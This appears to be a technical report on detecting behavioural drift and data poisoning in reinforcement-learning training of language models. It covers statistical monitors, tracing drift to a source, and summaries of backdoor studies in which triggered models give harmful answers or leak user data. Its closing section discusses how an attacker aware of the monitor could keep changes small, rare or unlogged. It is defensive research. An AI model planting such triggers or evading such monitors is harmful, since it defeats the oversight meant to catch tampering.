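A team should report the size of a shift as well as its p-value, because with enough outputs even a trivial shift is statistically significant. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar, 2025) calculates both when comparing a model's outputs before and after a change.

### How many outputs it takes

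Suppose csvlark's true share rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To detect this with equal samples from both checkpoints, a team needs roughly

$$n = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

outputs from each. The value $z_\alpha$ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. The value $z_\beta$ depends on the desired chance of detection and is 0.84 for 80%. For a rise from 0.2% to 1%, the fraction is 0.0119 divided by 0.000064, or 186, so the team needs about 1,460 outputs per checkpoint.

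A team that tests 1,000 features at once can divide the 5% significance level by 1,000 (a Bonferroni correction). This raises $z_\alpha$ to 4.06 and the number of outputs required to about 4,460, which is about three times as many as for a single feature.

These figures are rough because the formula treats the counts as normally distributed. At 0.2%, a sample of 1,460 should contain about three csvlark solutions, and the normal curve fits such small counts badly. A standard correction brings the formula closer to an exact test and raises the two required sample sizes to about 1,700 and 4,700.

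The formula also assumes independent outputs, but rollouts for the same prompt tend to resemble one another. *OpenThoughts-Agent* used 64 prompts per step with eight rollouts each. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between rollouts for the same prompt, the 512 rollouts in a step provide only about as much information as 165 independent ones when different steps use different prompts. The team would then need to combine about nine steps to reach the equivalent of 1,460 independent rollouts, and about 27 to reach 4,460. The run had 48 steps. A team can estimate the actual correlation from its own log. The problem is smaller on a fixed probe set, because both checkpoints answer the same prompts and differences between prompts largely cancel out.

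### Looking at the data repeatedly

A monitor tests for drift at every checkpoint, but an ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if it is run once. If a team adds data in ten equal batches and tests the accumulated data at the 5% level after each batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Testing only at the end would keep that chance at 5%, but the team would lose the early warning.

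Sequential tests solve this by measuring evidence with e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings from betting against the hypothesis of no change, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence of a change.

In such a game for csvlark, the team samples one new solution per prompt from the reference and one from the later checkpoint, and keeps the pair only if exactly one solution imports csvlark. If nothing has changed, that solution is equally likely to come from either model. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit and, for each pair kept, bets half her money that the solution importing csvlark came from the later checkpoint. Her money is multiplied by 1.5 if she is right and by 0.5 if she is wrong. These average to 1, so she can't expect to gain if nothing has changed.

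The team raises an alarm when the bettor's money reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. Eight correct bets in a row would bring her money to 25.6. If she got one bet wrong, she would need ten correct ones to reach the threshold, and she would then have 28.8.

It doesn't matter how often the team checks the total. If a fair game gave her more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, she could stop as soon as she got there, and her average winnings would exceed the 1 unit she started with. A fair game doesn't allow that. This result is Ville's inequality. If $W_t$ is her money after round $t$, then without a change

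$$P\big(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha .$$

The bettor may change her strategy at any time, as long as she fixes each bet before seeing its outcome. Each round also requires fresh outputs from both models. If the team reused the same reference solutions for each new checkpoint, an unlucky sample would distort every round in the same direction.

### A test with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply this method to any behaviour that a program can score from 0 to 1. They call the task behavioral shift auditing. Both models answer each prompt, and a small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier batches, chooses the bet. For one prompt with reference score $b$ and new score $b'$, the bettor's money changes by the factor

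$$S = \frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}} .$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the amount of drift that the monitor accepts before it raises an alarm. With $\epsilon = 0$, any change counts. With a higher tolerance, dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ slightly reduces the return on every bet, so the bettor profits in the long run only if the two models differ by more than $\epsilon$.

The test measures that difference as the largest average gap between $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ that any allowed network $\phi$ could produce. Because the outputs of $\phi$ must lie between −½ and ½, the distance for a yes-or-no feature is at most the difference in rates. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows a rise from 50% to 51%, or from 0.1% to 1.1%.

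In the main experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. They tested for any change in toxicity, with the tolerance set to zero. The test raised an alarm within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of repetitions, even for the fine-tuned checkpoints closest to the originals, and it needed fewer samples when the change was larger. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

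For comparison, they also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 samples, up to 4,000. This repeated test raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test's rate never exceeded 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, that is a difference of only one or two runs, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to prefer it.

To choose a tolerance, the researchers measured differences they considered harmless. Changing only the sampling settings of Llama 3 8B produced a toxicity distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance and 4,000 samples, the test still flagged all five versions of the model they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. For translation, they set the tolerance to the distance between a plain prompt and one with worked examples, which was 0.0072 for the 8B model. The test then distinguished that model from a stronger translation model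 in nearly every run after only 100 samples.

For the 70B version of Llama 3, the same procedure gave a tolerance of 0.0604, about eight times as high. With that tolerance, the test found no difference from another translation model within 600 samples. A tolerance based on harmless variation can be very loose if the model is sensitive to its prompt. The estimated distance also kept rising as the network received more data, sometimes until the dataset ran out, so a team should estimate the tolerance with about as many samples as the test will use.

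The researchers say that the test isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, which may not appear on general prompts. It also needs a scoring function, so it can't reveal a feature that nobody has thought of.

### Fingerprints and change points

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combines energy distance with e-values to monitor models that companies serve over the internet. Every few hours, the system sends each prompt in a fixed set several times, for 800 requests in total, and embeds the first token of each response. It sums the energy distances over all prompts and obtains a p-value from a permutation test. It then accumulates evidence from the series of p-values and, if this evidence passes a threshold, reports a change and makes the newest fingerprint the reference.

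In tests on a self-hosted model, the fingerprinting method detected a change of model family, model version, inference software or numerical precision at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It produced no false alarms in these tests.

The result for inference software suggests that an upgrade halfway through a training run could look like drift in the model. To monitor training, the design would also need to sample more than the first token, which carries almost no information about the packages a coding answer imports. The handling of the reference would need to change too. If the reference moves forward after each alarm, comparisons no longer measure total drift, so a team should keep the starting model as a second reference.

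A separate difficulty is that nobody knows in advance when a change will begin. A bettor who loses money over 300 quiet steps has little left to bet when csvlark starts to spread. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, deal with this by starting a new bettor with 1 unit at every observation and adding up all their money. The total $M_t$ follows

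$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet and $r_t$ is the new output's score minus the average score in a calibration set, a sample from before any change.

This guarantee bounds the average wait for a false alarm, unlike Ville's inequality. With an alarm threshold of $1/\alpha$, the average wait is at least about $1/\alpha$ observations if the calibration set is large enough. A threshold of 1,000 would be far too low for a team that samples 1,000 outputs per checkpoint, because it could produce about one false alarm per checkpoint.

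The scoring rule in this system can also change as data arrive. Zhou and colleagues note that a narrow measure is sensitive to the expected shift but may miss others, while a broad one covers more shifts but takes longer to detect each. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest of their monitors used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, which soon generated one about whether a review mentioned the ambiance. On real notes from a medical transcription system, monitors based on embeddings were faster at detecting a change in overall structure caused by a software update.

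These shifts were far larger than the early spread of a rare package. Calibration sets of only 30 examples were enough in the experiments, but 30 solutions would usually contain no csvlark, so every later appearance would count as evidence of a change. The method also assumes that outputs come from one stable distribution until the change. The model changes at every training step, so a monitor with no tolerance will eventually raise an alarm for almost any feature, even in a clean run.

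### Thousands of tests at once

A team that tracks 200 features in 20 environments at 10 checkpoints runs 40,000 tests. At a 1% error rate, it should expect 400 false alarms if nothing has changed. The false alarms will often cluster, because features such as line count and token count move together.

The strictest remedy is a Bonferroni correction over all 40,000 tests. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% by raising an alarm only when a test's p-value is below about 1 in a million. Detecting csvlark's rise from 0.2% to 1% would then take about 6,000 outputs per environment at each checkpoint, or 120,000 across all environments.

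A betting test reduces this burden because one game can run across all the checkpoints. That leaves 4,000 games, one for each feature in each environment, and an alarm threshold of 80,000 units. The bettor in the csvlark game would need 28 correct bets in a row instead of eight. Richter and colleagues likewise suggest a Bonferroni correction for a team that wants a separate tolerance for each behaviour.

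Retesting often takes fewer resources. The team can test each of the 400 alarms again on fresh outputs at a 1% threshold, which would leave about four false ones. It can also assign most of its allowed false-alarm rate to the features that matter most, for example by testing packages and hosts at a looser threshold than comment style. It has to set these thresholds before looking at the results.

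### Why environments need separate measurements

Pooling all the environments would avoid most of these tests, but a pooled rate can hide a shift in one environment. Suppose each of 20 environments supplies 500 independent solutions per checkpoint, and csvlark's share is 0.2% in every environment. The share then rises to 3% in the data-file environment and stays the same in the others. The count in that environment goes from 1 to 15, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons. The pooled count goes from 20 to 34 out of 10,000, which would happen by chance about once in 13.

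Opposite changes in individual metrics can cancel out in an average. The two models that Raj and colleagues trained had almost the same average over 33 benchmark metrics (0.66119 and 0.66123), but their scores on individual benchmarks differed by as much as 33 points.

A pooled rate can also move when the model's habits haven't changed, because discarding groups with equal rewards alters the mix of environments. Raj and colleagues discarded 22% of all rollouts in this way. They give the share of the remaining groups that comes from environment $e$ as

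$$s_{\text{effective},e} \propto s_{\text{nominal},e}\; p_{\text{mixed},e},$$

where $s_{\text{nominal},e}$ is the environment's planned share and $p_{\text{mixed},e}$ is the fraction of its groups with more than one reward value. Both factors are shown below for an invented mix of three environments.

| Environment | Planned share | Mixed groups, early | Effective share, early | Mixed groups, late | Effective share, late |
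|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data files | 10% | 80% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Maths | 60% | 20% | 37.5% | 20% | 48% |
| Web servers | 30% | 40% | 37.5% | 40% | 48% |

Early on, the data-file tasks have a weight of 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The other two have 0.12 each, so data files make up 0.08 / 0.32, or 25%, of the groups that train the model. Later the model solves nearly all the data-file tasks, and their share of these groups drops to 4%. If csvlark appears in 5% of data-file solutions and 0.1% of the others throughout, its pooled share falls from 1.3% to 0.3%. A team that looked only at the pooled share would think the package was disappearing.

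The mixed fraction can drop quickly as pass rates rise. If every task in an environment has a pass rate of 50%, over 99% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 95%, only about 34% do.

The monitor should measure each environment separately and, if the team wants an overall figure, average the results with fixed weights. It should also count features before the training system discards any groups. Raj and colleagues could analyse only 80,000 of about 125,800 rollouts because each log file stopped at 20,000 records. The files didn't record the training step either, so the researchers had to infer it by matching average rewards to the training curve.

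## How can drift from learning be told apart from drift caused by a poison?

A team that measures each environment separately may learn that csvlark is spreading in the data-file tasks, but not why. The model may have found a good library, the verifier may have a bug, or someone may have tampered with the tasks. To find out which, the team has to trace the drift back to whatever reinforces it. OpenAI's search for the source of its models' goblin metaphors is the best-documented example of such tracing, although the cause in that case was accidental.

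### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

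A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and a second analysis found that most mentions of "goblin" came from one setting, ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that setting.

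This did not yet point to training as the cause, because the setting's instructions asked for playful language. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the rollouts that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

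That figure is a share of datasets, and OpenAI doesn't say how much extra reward a goblin earned or how many datasets it audited. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. If goblins had no effect on the reward, and each dataset was equally likely to show higher or lower scores for them, the probability of higher scores in 16 or more of 21 datasets would be about 1.3%. The creatures therefore probably did raise the reward, but the effect on any one rollout may have been small.

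The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. It concluded that the habit had transferred from personality training to everything else.

OpenAI also describes a loop that could have spread the habit further. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful rollouts mention goblins, so goblins become more common in later rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

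OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the rule, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The rule became public when OpenAI posted material from Codex on GitHub, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* noted that the prompt contained it twice.

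The investigation shows that a team can trace an unforeseen habit to one reward among many by counting words and comparing rollouts. But this can be slow. OpenAI had already started training its next model by the time it understood the problem.

The case is weaker evidence about attacks. Users noticed the goblins and complained, but they would have no reason to complain about an import that works. The investigators could inspect the reward because it was OpenAI's own, and nobody had tried to disguise its effect. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, which would have tested its explanation directly. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers after OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, but this also removed the instructions to be playful.

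### Concentration in one environment

For csvlark, the data-file environment corresponds to the Nerdy setting. If the package appears in 10% of solutions there and 0.2% elsewhere, the team can investigate that environment first.

To rule out innocent explanations, the team can install csvlark in every sandbox and compare only tasks that read a CSV file. If csvlark is still rare outside the suspect environment, neither the subject of the tasks nor the availability of the package explains the difference.

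A habit can also become less concentrated as it spreads. In the goblin case, mentions grew by a similar proportion with and without the persona, which would leave the ratio between the two rates roughly unchanged. But if csvlark spread faster outside the data-file tasks than inside them, the two shares would converge, and comparing them at a late checkpoint would no longer help identify the source. The comparison is therefore most informative at early checkpoints.

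### Reward uplift within the same prompt

The next step is to check whether rollouts with csvlark earn more. For a group $g$ of rollouts to one prompt, let $W_g$ be those with the feature and $N_g$ those without. The uplift in that group is

$$d_g = \frac{1}{|W_g|}\sum_{i\in W_g} r_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N_g|}\sum_{i\in N_g} r_i .$$

The team then averages $d_g$ over all groups that contain both kinds of rollout. Raj and colleagues used this estimator to compare scripts.

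Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to one data-file task. Four use csvlark, and three of those pass, for a mean reward of 0.75. Of the 12 that don't, six pass, for a mean of 0.50. The uplift is 0.25, but one group is weak evidence. If the nine passes were distributed at random among the 16 solutions, at least three of the four csvlark solutions would pass 39% of the time. The team would need about ten prompts with similar results to have a good chance of showing that the difference is real.

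Comparing rollouts to the same prompt matters because a model may use csvlark more often on easy tasks. Suppose easy tasks have a pass rate of 90% and hard ones 30%, whichever library the model uses. If 80% of the csvlark solutions and 40% of the other solutions are for easy tasks, the csvlark solutions pass 78% of the time and the others 54%. This 24-point gap comes entirely from the difference in task difficulty, and the uplift within each prompt is zero.

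Even within one prompt, solutions that use csvlark may differ from the rest in other ways. The model might use the package when it writes longer and more careful programs, and the care, rather than the package, might earn the reward. The script uplift of 0.168 is only an association for the same reason.

Groups that contain both kinds of rollout can disappear quickly. In fresh samples from the model that Raj and colleagues trained, both scripts appeared in 1.7% of prompt groups at step 20, 0.9% at step 30 and none at step 40. Discarding groups whose rewards are all equal also distorts the average uplift. The uplift in those groups is zero, so the average over the remaining groups is further from zero than the true average.

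If the reward has several terms, the team should calculate the uplift for each, since a total can hide a term that favours the feature. If the share of outputs with the feature rises but no term shows an uplift, this environment's reward is less likely to be the cause. The habit may have carried over from another environment, or something in the task files may be prompting it.

### Rewriting the feature away

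A team can test whether csvlark itself earns the extra reward by replacing it and rescoring the solutions. For simple calls, a script can swap in Python's csv module. Harder cases need a language model to rewrite the program. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a paper about learned reward models, says that perfect counterfactual texts are intractable to generate and settles for approximations by a language model. ​

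That paper (2025) has the language model change one attribute of an answer and as little else as possible.

Even a careful rewriter changes more than it was asked to, which can bias the result. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE*, using film reviews scored by a learned reward model. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made the opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

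Their remedy is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o rewrote that review again so that it began with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had made no difference. With $\mathrm{Re}(y, \cdot)$ for a rewrite of solution $y$ and $R$ for its reward, the estimate for a solution that used csvlark is

$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,\text{csv}),\text{csvlark})\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,\text{csv})\big).$$

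Both programs in this comparison have been through the rewriter, so its tidying affects both. Suppose csvlark adds 0.25 to the pass rate, and the rewriter adds another 0.15 by fixing bugs. The csvlark solutions pass at 0.75 before rewriting and at 0.65 once rewritten to use the csv module, a difference of only 0.10, which understates csvlark's effect. After the second rewrite they pass at 0.90, and subtracting 0.65 gives the correct 0.25.

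The method's proof assumes that the rewriter's side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to that of the feature. The second assumption suits a learned reward model better than a set of unit tests. A program with two bugs fails just like a program with one, so fixing one bug may not change the reward. For code, a mechanical swap that leaves every other line unchanged is safer where possible.

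The test may also give different results depending on whether csvlark is removed or added. Removing it from solutions that used it shows how much it helped where the model chose it, while adding it to the other solutions shows how much it would help there. If the model chooses csvlark mainly for badly formatted files, removing it could have a large effect and adding it almost none. To explain drift that has already happened, the team should start with removal.

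### Three causes with the same score

Suppose the earlier pass rates, 0.75 with csvlark and 0.50 without, hold on average over many prompts. The team replaces csvlark with the csv module and changes nothing else. If the rewritten solutions still pass at 0.75, csvlark was correlated with passing but didn't cause it. If the pass rate falls to 0.50, csvlark caused the whole increase, which could happen in at least three ways.

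The csvlark library may be useful because real data files often contain badly formatted rows, and it may read them correctly where typical code using the csv module does not.

The verifier may be biased, perhaps by tolerating small errors in totals printed in csvlark's number format. Half of the csvlark solutions would then pass with correct totals, and another quarter would pass with wrong ones.

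Or the supplier may have rigged the sandbox by writing half of the files with an unusual escape sequence that csvlark reads correctly and typical csv code misreads.

The table shows pass rates before and after replacing csvlark, measured first with the original verifier and sandbox and then with trusted substitutes. All values are invented.

| Source of the advantage | Original verifier and sandbox | Trusted verifier, original sandbox | Trusted verifier and sandbox |
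|---|---|---|---|
| Useful library | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Biased verifier | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Rigged sandbox | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.75 |

A trusted verifier exposes the biased one by rejecting the wrong totals, but it can't expose the rigged sandbox. On the supplier's files, csvlark produces correct totals and the rewritten programs produce wrong ones, so every accurate verifier will pass the csvlark programs and fail the rewritten ones. Rewriting changes the solution but not the environment, so an advantage built into the environment looks the same as one that comes from a useful library. The team can tell the two apart only by replacing the files as well.

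### Replacing documents and sandbox contents

A trusted sandbox needs a fresh installation of Python, packages downloaded from the public registry, and data files from another source. The team should replace one of these at a time. If csvlark's advantage disappears with new files but remains with a fresh installation of Python, the cause is in the files.

Documents need a different test, because they can spread a habit without affecting the reward. Suppose a README file in each task recommends csvlark. Most solutions then use it and pass about as often as the others, so the uplift is about zero, but training still reinforces whatever the passing solutions contain. The team can edit the recommendation in the README, sample new solutions and count how many import csvlark.

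*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated system that runs experiments of this kind on prompts. An investigating model finds an odd behaviour, changes something in the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

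They also tested whether three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, could help predict the result of an edit. None improved on a predictor that saw only the transcript. A team that suspects a README should therefore edit it and resample, rather than rely on the features that are active when the model reads it.

Samples of 30 solutions would be too small for a rare package. At a share of 10%, csvlark would appear only about three times, so the team would need several hundred solutions before and after the edit. A new README might also differ in more than the missing recommendation, for example by being shorter or clearer. As a control, the team can make the same other changes to the README but keep the recommendation.

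Karvonen and colleagues explain which part of an input brings out a behaviour, but say they don't explain which training data produced it. For csvlark, the README may have taught the model the import early in training but no longer be what brings it out later. Once the model habitually imports csvlark, it may do so whatever the README says, so the team should run this test on a checkpoint from soon after the new tasks arrived. Karvonen and colleagues edited prompts in their experiments, so it is an inference that the method would work as well on the contents of a sandbox.

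Replacement files can mislead if they are too clean. If customers' files contain badly formatted rows and the replacements don't, a useful library will lose its advantage in the trusted sandbox, and drift toward that library will look as if a rigged sandbox caused it. The replacements should therefore resemble the files the finished model will handle.

### Retraining without the environment

The most direct way to find the source is to train again without it. In the running example, the team can go back to step 300, before the suspect data-file tasks joined the mix, and train several short branches:

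- one with the original mix,
- one without the suspect tasks,
- one with data-file tasks from a trusted supplier in their place,
- one without an unrelated environment of about the same size.

If csvlark rises in every branch that includes the suspect tasks and in no other, those tasks are the source. If it also rises with the trusted supplier's tasks, data-file work in general seems to favour it, and the rise is more likely to come from csvlark being a useful library. The branch that leaves out an unrelated environment shows how much csvlark's share changes just because the training mix is different.

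*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports the closest experiment. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and taught it to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving a bonus to some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT". Retraining without the rollouts that had received the bonus reduced the share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts did not change the share on any seed.

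The result is encouraging, but the drop of 0.15 is small, only three prompts out of 20. The runs also predate Nautiyal's checks that each run had started afresh. Those checks revealed that one run had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed its checkpoints with that attempt's, which would invalidate a comparison between branches.

Nautiyal had also fine-tuned the model on ten examples of the habit before reinforcement learning, and on one seed about 65% of the test prompts still produced QZXBT after he removed the rewarded rollouts. A csvlark habit already present at step 300 could likewise persist in every branch.

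Each branch takes a lot of compute, so a team with 20 environments wouldn't want to remove them one at a time. If only one environment causes the drift, the team can find it in about five rounds by leaving out half of the remaining candidates each time and checking whether the drift persists. This fails if two environments produce the same habit, because either can sustain it without the other.

Gradient attribution takes less compute than retraining. It ranks rollouts by how closely their effect on the model's weights matches the direction that would produce the behaviour. Nautiyal tested several versions. They identified the responsible training steps at more than four times the rate of chance, but so did ranking by the size of the gradient alone. None of the versions could pick out the responsible rollouts within the steps that had trained the model. A finer test of individual rollouts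 gave different results on two samples from the same checkpoint. For now, these methods can't replace retraining.

### Comparison with other seeds

Repeating the original run with other random seeds shows whether the drift was due to chance. Runs on the same data can produce different output patterns, as happened with the small Llama and Gemma models, so a package that spreads on only one seed of five may have done so because of chance early in training. If it spreads on all five, the cause is probably in the data, the reward or the algorithm.

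This comparison can't distinguish a useful library from a planted one, because both would spread on most seeds. A weak result on one seed also doesn't show that the data is free of poison. In Nautiyal's main experiment, the planted habit appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts across three seeds with identical settings.

That variation also affects how a team should compare branches. If the team trains three seeds of each branch, and both branches vary as much as those three runs, the average difference would have to exceed about 0.68 to be significant at the 5% level. Matching the branches by seed can make a much smaller difference significant. Nautiyal's three drops average only 0.27, but they are similar in size, so a paired test gives a p-value just under 0.05.

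### Does the feature help elsewhere, and whom does it help?

A useful library should also help outside the environment where the model learned to use it. The team can collect CSV tasks from other suppliers or its own engineers, require csvlark in half of the solutions and the csv module in the other half, and use a trusted verifier to compare their pass rates. If the pass rate with csvlark is 0.25 higher in the suspect environment but no higher elsewhere, the environment is giving csvlark an advantage that it doesn't have in ordinary work.

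The starting model should write these solutions rather than the latest checkpoint. After thousands of rewarded csvlark solutions, the latest checkpoint may do better with csvlark than with the alternatives simply because it has had more practice with it. A library may also be useful for only one unusual file format, so a lack of benefit elsewhere doesn't prove tampering. A real benefit doesn't rule out an attack either, since the harm may come only with a later release.

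Drift also deserves more suspicion when someone would gain from it. An import, a host or a recommended product often has an identifiable owner who could profit, while nobody profits from goblin metaphors, longer answers or bullet points. Drift towards one owner's product is especially suspicious if that owner also contributed to the environment.

But almost every package has an owner who gains when people use it, so the existence of a beneficiary is weak evidence of poisoning. A link between the owner and the supplier is stronger evidence, but it can also be innocent, because programmers tend to write examples with tools they know, including their own. Some attacks also have no specific beneficiary. For example, a model that often disables certificate checks helps anyone who can intercept the traffic.

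None of these tests will reveal a habit that never appears in the outputs the team examines, such as one that occurs only when a trigger is present.

### A cause is not an intention

Together, these tests can identify which tasks produced a drift and which part of those tasks was responsible. They can't show that the cause was poison, because training material is poisoned only if someone altered it on purpose, and an accidental defect can look exactly like a deliberate one.

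*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports such a defect in OLMo 2, an open language model. The model refused harmful requests, but complied with about 7.6% of them when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. An investigator would expect a planted trigger to work the same way, with an innocuous phrase changing the model's behaviour.

They traced it to the model's preference training, in which it learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In the pairs most associated with the behaviour, the answer marked as better typically complied with a harmful request and the other refused. Removing the 30,000 most suspect of 378,341 pairs and retraining lowered the harmful rate to 2.9%, whereas removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.7%.

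When they instead kept the suspect pairs and reversed their labels, the rate fell to 1.7%. But reversing the labels on 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%, so correcting the suspect pairs doesn't explain the whole drop.

Twenty language models had written the answers, and some supplied far more than their share of the suspect pairs. Removing every pair whose better answer came from the four most over-represented models reduced the harmful rate to 2.3%. If those four models had been companies selling data to a lab, this result would have looked like strong evidence against them.

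Xiao and Aranguri conclude that nobody planted the pairs, based on what they knew about how the dataset was made. An automated process had collected the answers, and GPT-4o had graded them and chosen the best. But an attacker who had slipped the same pairs into the dataset would have produced the same behaviour and the same results on retraining.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian. This happened because someone had translated the prompts in its fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. An attacker could have built the same dataset to teach the model to switch languages.

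A sandbox like the rigged one could also arise by accident. Suppose the supplier downloaded its files from a public data portal where half of them happen to use the unusual escape sequence, compared with 4% of files elsewhere. If csvlark raises the pass rate by 0.50 on affected files and has no effect on the rest, its advantage is 0.25 in the environment and 0.02 in ordinary work. A supplier who chose that portal to promote csvlark would have delivered the same files, so the uplift, the rescored solutions and the retrained branches would be identical. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the supplier's edit history and messages, or records of who owns the package.

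## How much can an attacker who knows the monitor still get through?

An attacker who knows how the monitor works can still get a behaviour past it if the change is small, appears only on rare inputs, builds up slowly, or affects a feature that nobody logs. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because it can only reinforce what the model produces in training, and the lab logs those rollouts.

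A team should assume that the attacker knows how the monitor works. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of computer security that a defence must not depend on its workings being secret. So suppose the supplier of the csvlark tasks knows which features the lab logs, what tolerance it uses, and which checkpoint is the reference. As before, the supplier controls one environment and can't see the logs.

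### What poisoning studies have measured

Guo and colleagues trained five models on maths, science and code, with and without 200 poisoned samples, which made up about 2% of the data. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths.

| Model | Harmful answers with the trigger | Safety score without the trigger | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 35.0% | 61.1% |
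| After clean training | 15.6% | 33.5% | 64.7% |
| After poisoned training | 67.1% | 33.2% | 65.0% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned model was about as safe and accurate as the clean one. The training reward and the entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are, also looked normal. Guo and colleagues tried four existing defences, which reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average. None of them tracks output features across checkpoints.

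The attack worked about equally well on training sets of about 8,000 to 13,000 problems, as long as the number of poisoned samples stayed the same. If that also held for a set of 200,000 problems, the poisoned share would be only 0.1%, but this is an extrapolation.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied a supply chain closer to the market for environments. They compromised the environment in which a strong model recorded examples of completed tasks, and fine-tuned weaker models on the recordings. Poisoned recordings made up 5% of the data for a retail benchmark and 2.3% for a web-browsing one. After training, the models leaked user data in 100% of triggered retail tasks and 92% of triggered web-browsing tasks. Without the poisoned training, the same malicious text had already worked on 17% and 41% of tasks.

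The leak was hard to notice because it didn't interfere with the task. Success on the retail tasks rose from 22.6% before fine-tuning to 43.8% after, so the poisoned model looked like an improvement. When Boisvert and colleagues instead trained an agent to go to an attacker's website, it completed only 5% of its tasks, a failure any ordinary test would reveal.

Another detector looks for unusual patterns linked to the changes in a model's weights. In tests, it flagged every malicious case, but also 97% of harmless airline customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, because the data used to calibrate it differed from the test tasks. A drift monitor with a poorly matched reference could produce similar false alarms.

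Earlier poisoning attacks targeted features that a monitor might well log. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 attack on a learned reward model that made outputs much longer when a trigger was present, and another attack that made a model write negatively about a chosen company whenever the topic came up. Boisvert and colleagues cite work that forced models to include particular terms. These attacks are evidence that poisoning can steer length, wording and sentiment, but they worked through altered examples or learned rewards, without verifiers.

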